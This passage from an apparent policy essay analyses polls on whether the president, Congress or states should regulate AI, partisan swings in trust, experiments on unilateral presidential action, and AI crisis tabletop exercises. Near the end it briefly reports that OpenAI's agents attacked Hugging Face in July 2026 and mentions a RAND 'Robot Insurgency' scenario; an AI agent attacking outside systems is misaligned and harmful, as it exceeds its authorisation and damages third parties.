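Four polls asked more directly about who should be in charge. Fox News asked about this in the same December poll, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a second Fox poll, from May. Annenberg asked about the federal government and the states. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes broad preemption of state AI laws, collected results from other pollsters in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

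| Poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Whom they trust most to regulate AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11%, no regulation 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating" AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
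| Balara, May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Who has "a great deal of responsibility" | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Public Citizen, memo of April 2026 | Likely voters | Whom they trust more to regulate AI appropriately | 53% chose state and local leaders over "politicians in Congress" |

The December Fox poll is the only one of the four that separates the president from Congress, and few voters trusted him most to regulate AI. Overall, 44% approved of Trump's performance. Even if everyone who chose the president was among them, about three quarters of those who approved of him trusted someone else more or wanted no regulation. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws the day before polling began, yet more than twice as many voters chose the states as chose the president.

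This is the best polling evidence against executive control, but it has limits. Voters chose whom they trusted *most*, so someone who picked Congress might still accept a president suspending a dangerous model in an emergency. Others may have been thinking of Trump personally and would answer differently about the Commerce Department. The poll was also taken six months before the administration restricted Fable 5, which may have raised or lowered voters' trust in the President, depending on whether they approved.

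The tech industry's narrow lead is also a weak endorsement, because the margin of error is three points and the industry, the states and Congress were roughly level. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, points out that women and younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own products, although both groups were more likely than men and older voters to want slow, careful development. One explanation is that they distrusted politicians even more than companies. Only 36% of voters in that poll approved of the Democrats in Congress, and only 38% approved of the Republicans.

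The results on federal and state authority seem to contradict each other. Annenberg's respondents preferred the federal government to the states by more than three to one, and Republicans did so by 47% to 15%. Public Citizen cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government, also by more than three to one. Wording probably explains part of the difference. "Politicians in Congress" sounds worse than "the federal government", and a person can want the federal government to take the lead while trusting it less than the states. A third of Annenberg's respondents were also unsure, which suggests that many people do not have firm views.

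Voters who want national rules but do not trust Congress might support floor preemption, since states could still pass stricter rules. This is a guess, because none of the four questions offered that option. Public Citizen reports that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, but a moratorium is a much harsher form of preemption than a floor.

None of the four questions offered an independent body either. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. Respondents might imagine that such an agency would be independent of the White House. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, a president can almost certainly dismiss the heads of any agency that issues binding orders. Pollsters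 would have to tell respondents this to measure support for the agency that Congress could actually create.

### The November exit poll

In an NBC exit poll from the elections that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question was not about which branch should govern AI, so the figure does not show whom voters want in charge of it.

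The figure may not even show much about frontier models. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% answered "crucial" and 33% "major", but they describe the question as being about data centres. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, a view people can hold without having heard of the NSA's tests.

Local votes are consistent with these findings. Communities in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, and the industry's side won only one, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. These votes are good evidence that people want a say over what gets built near them. They offer little guidance on how to divide authority over model releases, because a county that can refuse a building permit still cannot judge whether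 a model helps someone make a pathogen.

Voters also had only a slight preference for the Democrats' approach to AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that, five weeks before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. The new Democratic majority therefore has good reason to think that voters care about AI, but less reason to think that they endorsed its plan for AI.

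### Loyalty to the President's party

People's confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends partly on who is president. Pew Research Center measured it in 2024, under Biden, and again under Trump, in a survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026 (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
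|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. By 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it, a swing of 29 points. Some of this swing may reflect changing views of AI rather than of the President, because the parties also moved apart in their views of companies. But that shift was only 13 points, and some of it may be a reaction to the companies' closeness to Trump. Loyalty to the President's party therefore probably explains at least half of the change in confidence in the government.

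The policy changed as well. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement and tried to override state laws, so Democrats who wanted strict rules had a good reason, unrelated to party loyalty, to lose confidence. The policy change doesn't easily explain why Republicans became more confident that the government could regulate AI effectively just as it was dropping the main federal rules, unless they thought effective regulation meant less regulation.

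AI is still less partisan than most subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than he had on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In the September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken just before Trump signed the accord with AI companies, 31% approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

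Party loyalty can undermine any arrangement that depends on trusting the President. If each change of party in the White House makes one side more suspicious of federal AI policy, some of the next president's supporters will want the old orders revoked. A statute that both parties had voted for might be less vulnerable to this. But Pew asked about the whole government, and a Democrat who distrusts Trump's Commerce Department may not trust it much more even if Congress wrote the rules it enforces.

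### Experiments on presidents who act alone

An experiment can separate what people think of a policy from what they think of the way a president adopted it, by randomly giving them different accounts of the same policy. This is hard to do with a poll. Two pairs of political scientists have run such experiments and reached different conclusions.

Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski argue in *No Blank Check* (2022) that Americans dislike presidents who act alone, even when they like the result. In three nationally representative survey experiments published in 2018, they varied whether a president achieved a policy by himself or through legislation that Congress passed. People judged both the president and the policy more harshly when he had acted alone. The penalty was largest among people who shared his policy goals, because opponents disliked what he was doing either way and their opinion had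 less room to fall.

Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner are more doubtful that people care about the method. In 2017 they published five experiments, also on national samples, that tested whether constitutional, partisan or policy concerns shaped people's views of unilateral action. Americans mostly supported an action if they liked the policy and belonged to the president's party. They did not instinctively reject unilateral action as a threat to checks and balances.

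In *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* (2020), Christenson and Kriner argue that public opinion still restrains a president when other politicians turn people against what he has done. The two pairs disagree mainly about whether voters penalize a president without prompting. Reeves and Rogowski think they do, because voters already dislike unilateral power, while Christenson and Kriner think somebody in Congress usually has to make the case first.

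If the first view is right, Trump lost some support over the Fable 5 controls even among people who wanted the model withdrawn, because he used a private letter rather than a statute. If the second is right, he lost little support until critics attacked the decision, and Democratic committees could make similar decisions more politically damaging from January 2027. Kagan's theory that voters hold presidents accountable for what agencies do also fits the second view better, because voters can hardly punish a decision that nobody tells them about.

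Both sets of experiments predate the AI orders of 2026 and dealt with more familiar policies. The penalty for unilateral action might be smaller for AI, because people may accept such action against a sudden danger, or larger, because so few voters trust the President most on this subject. Researchers could test this by describing the same 30-day suspension of a model to everyone and varying whether the President ordered it alone or used a power granted by Congress. They could also vary the President's party and whether an attack was under way. An effect that held for presidents of both parties would be much better evidence of support for divided oversight than another poll about Trump.

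### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, can help show how officials would make decisions under pressure, while surveys measure only what people think of those decisions. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first such exercise with companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from agencies and industry took part, and in January 2025 the agency published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The exercise was about cooperation between agencies and companies, so it did not test what Congress or a court could add.

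RAND, a research organisation, has run exercises in which participants play the President's senior security advisers. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, they had to respond to cyberattacks without knowing who or what was behind them. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem in July 2026, when it took days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But because all the participants play presidential advisers, the exercises cannot show whether the White House should decide alone. To test this, the organisers would have to run the same crisis under different rules. One group's rules could let the President suspend a model indefinitely, while another's could require a judge's approval within 72 hours. The organisers could then compare how long each group took to stop the dangerous model and how often it shut down a safe one.
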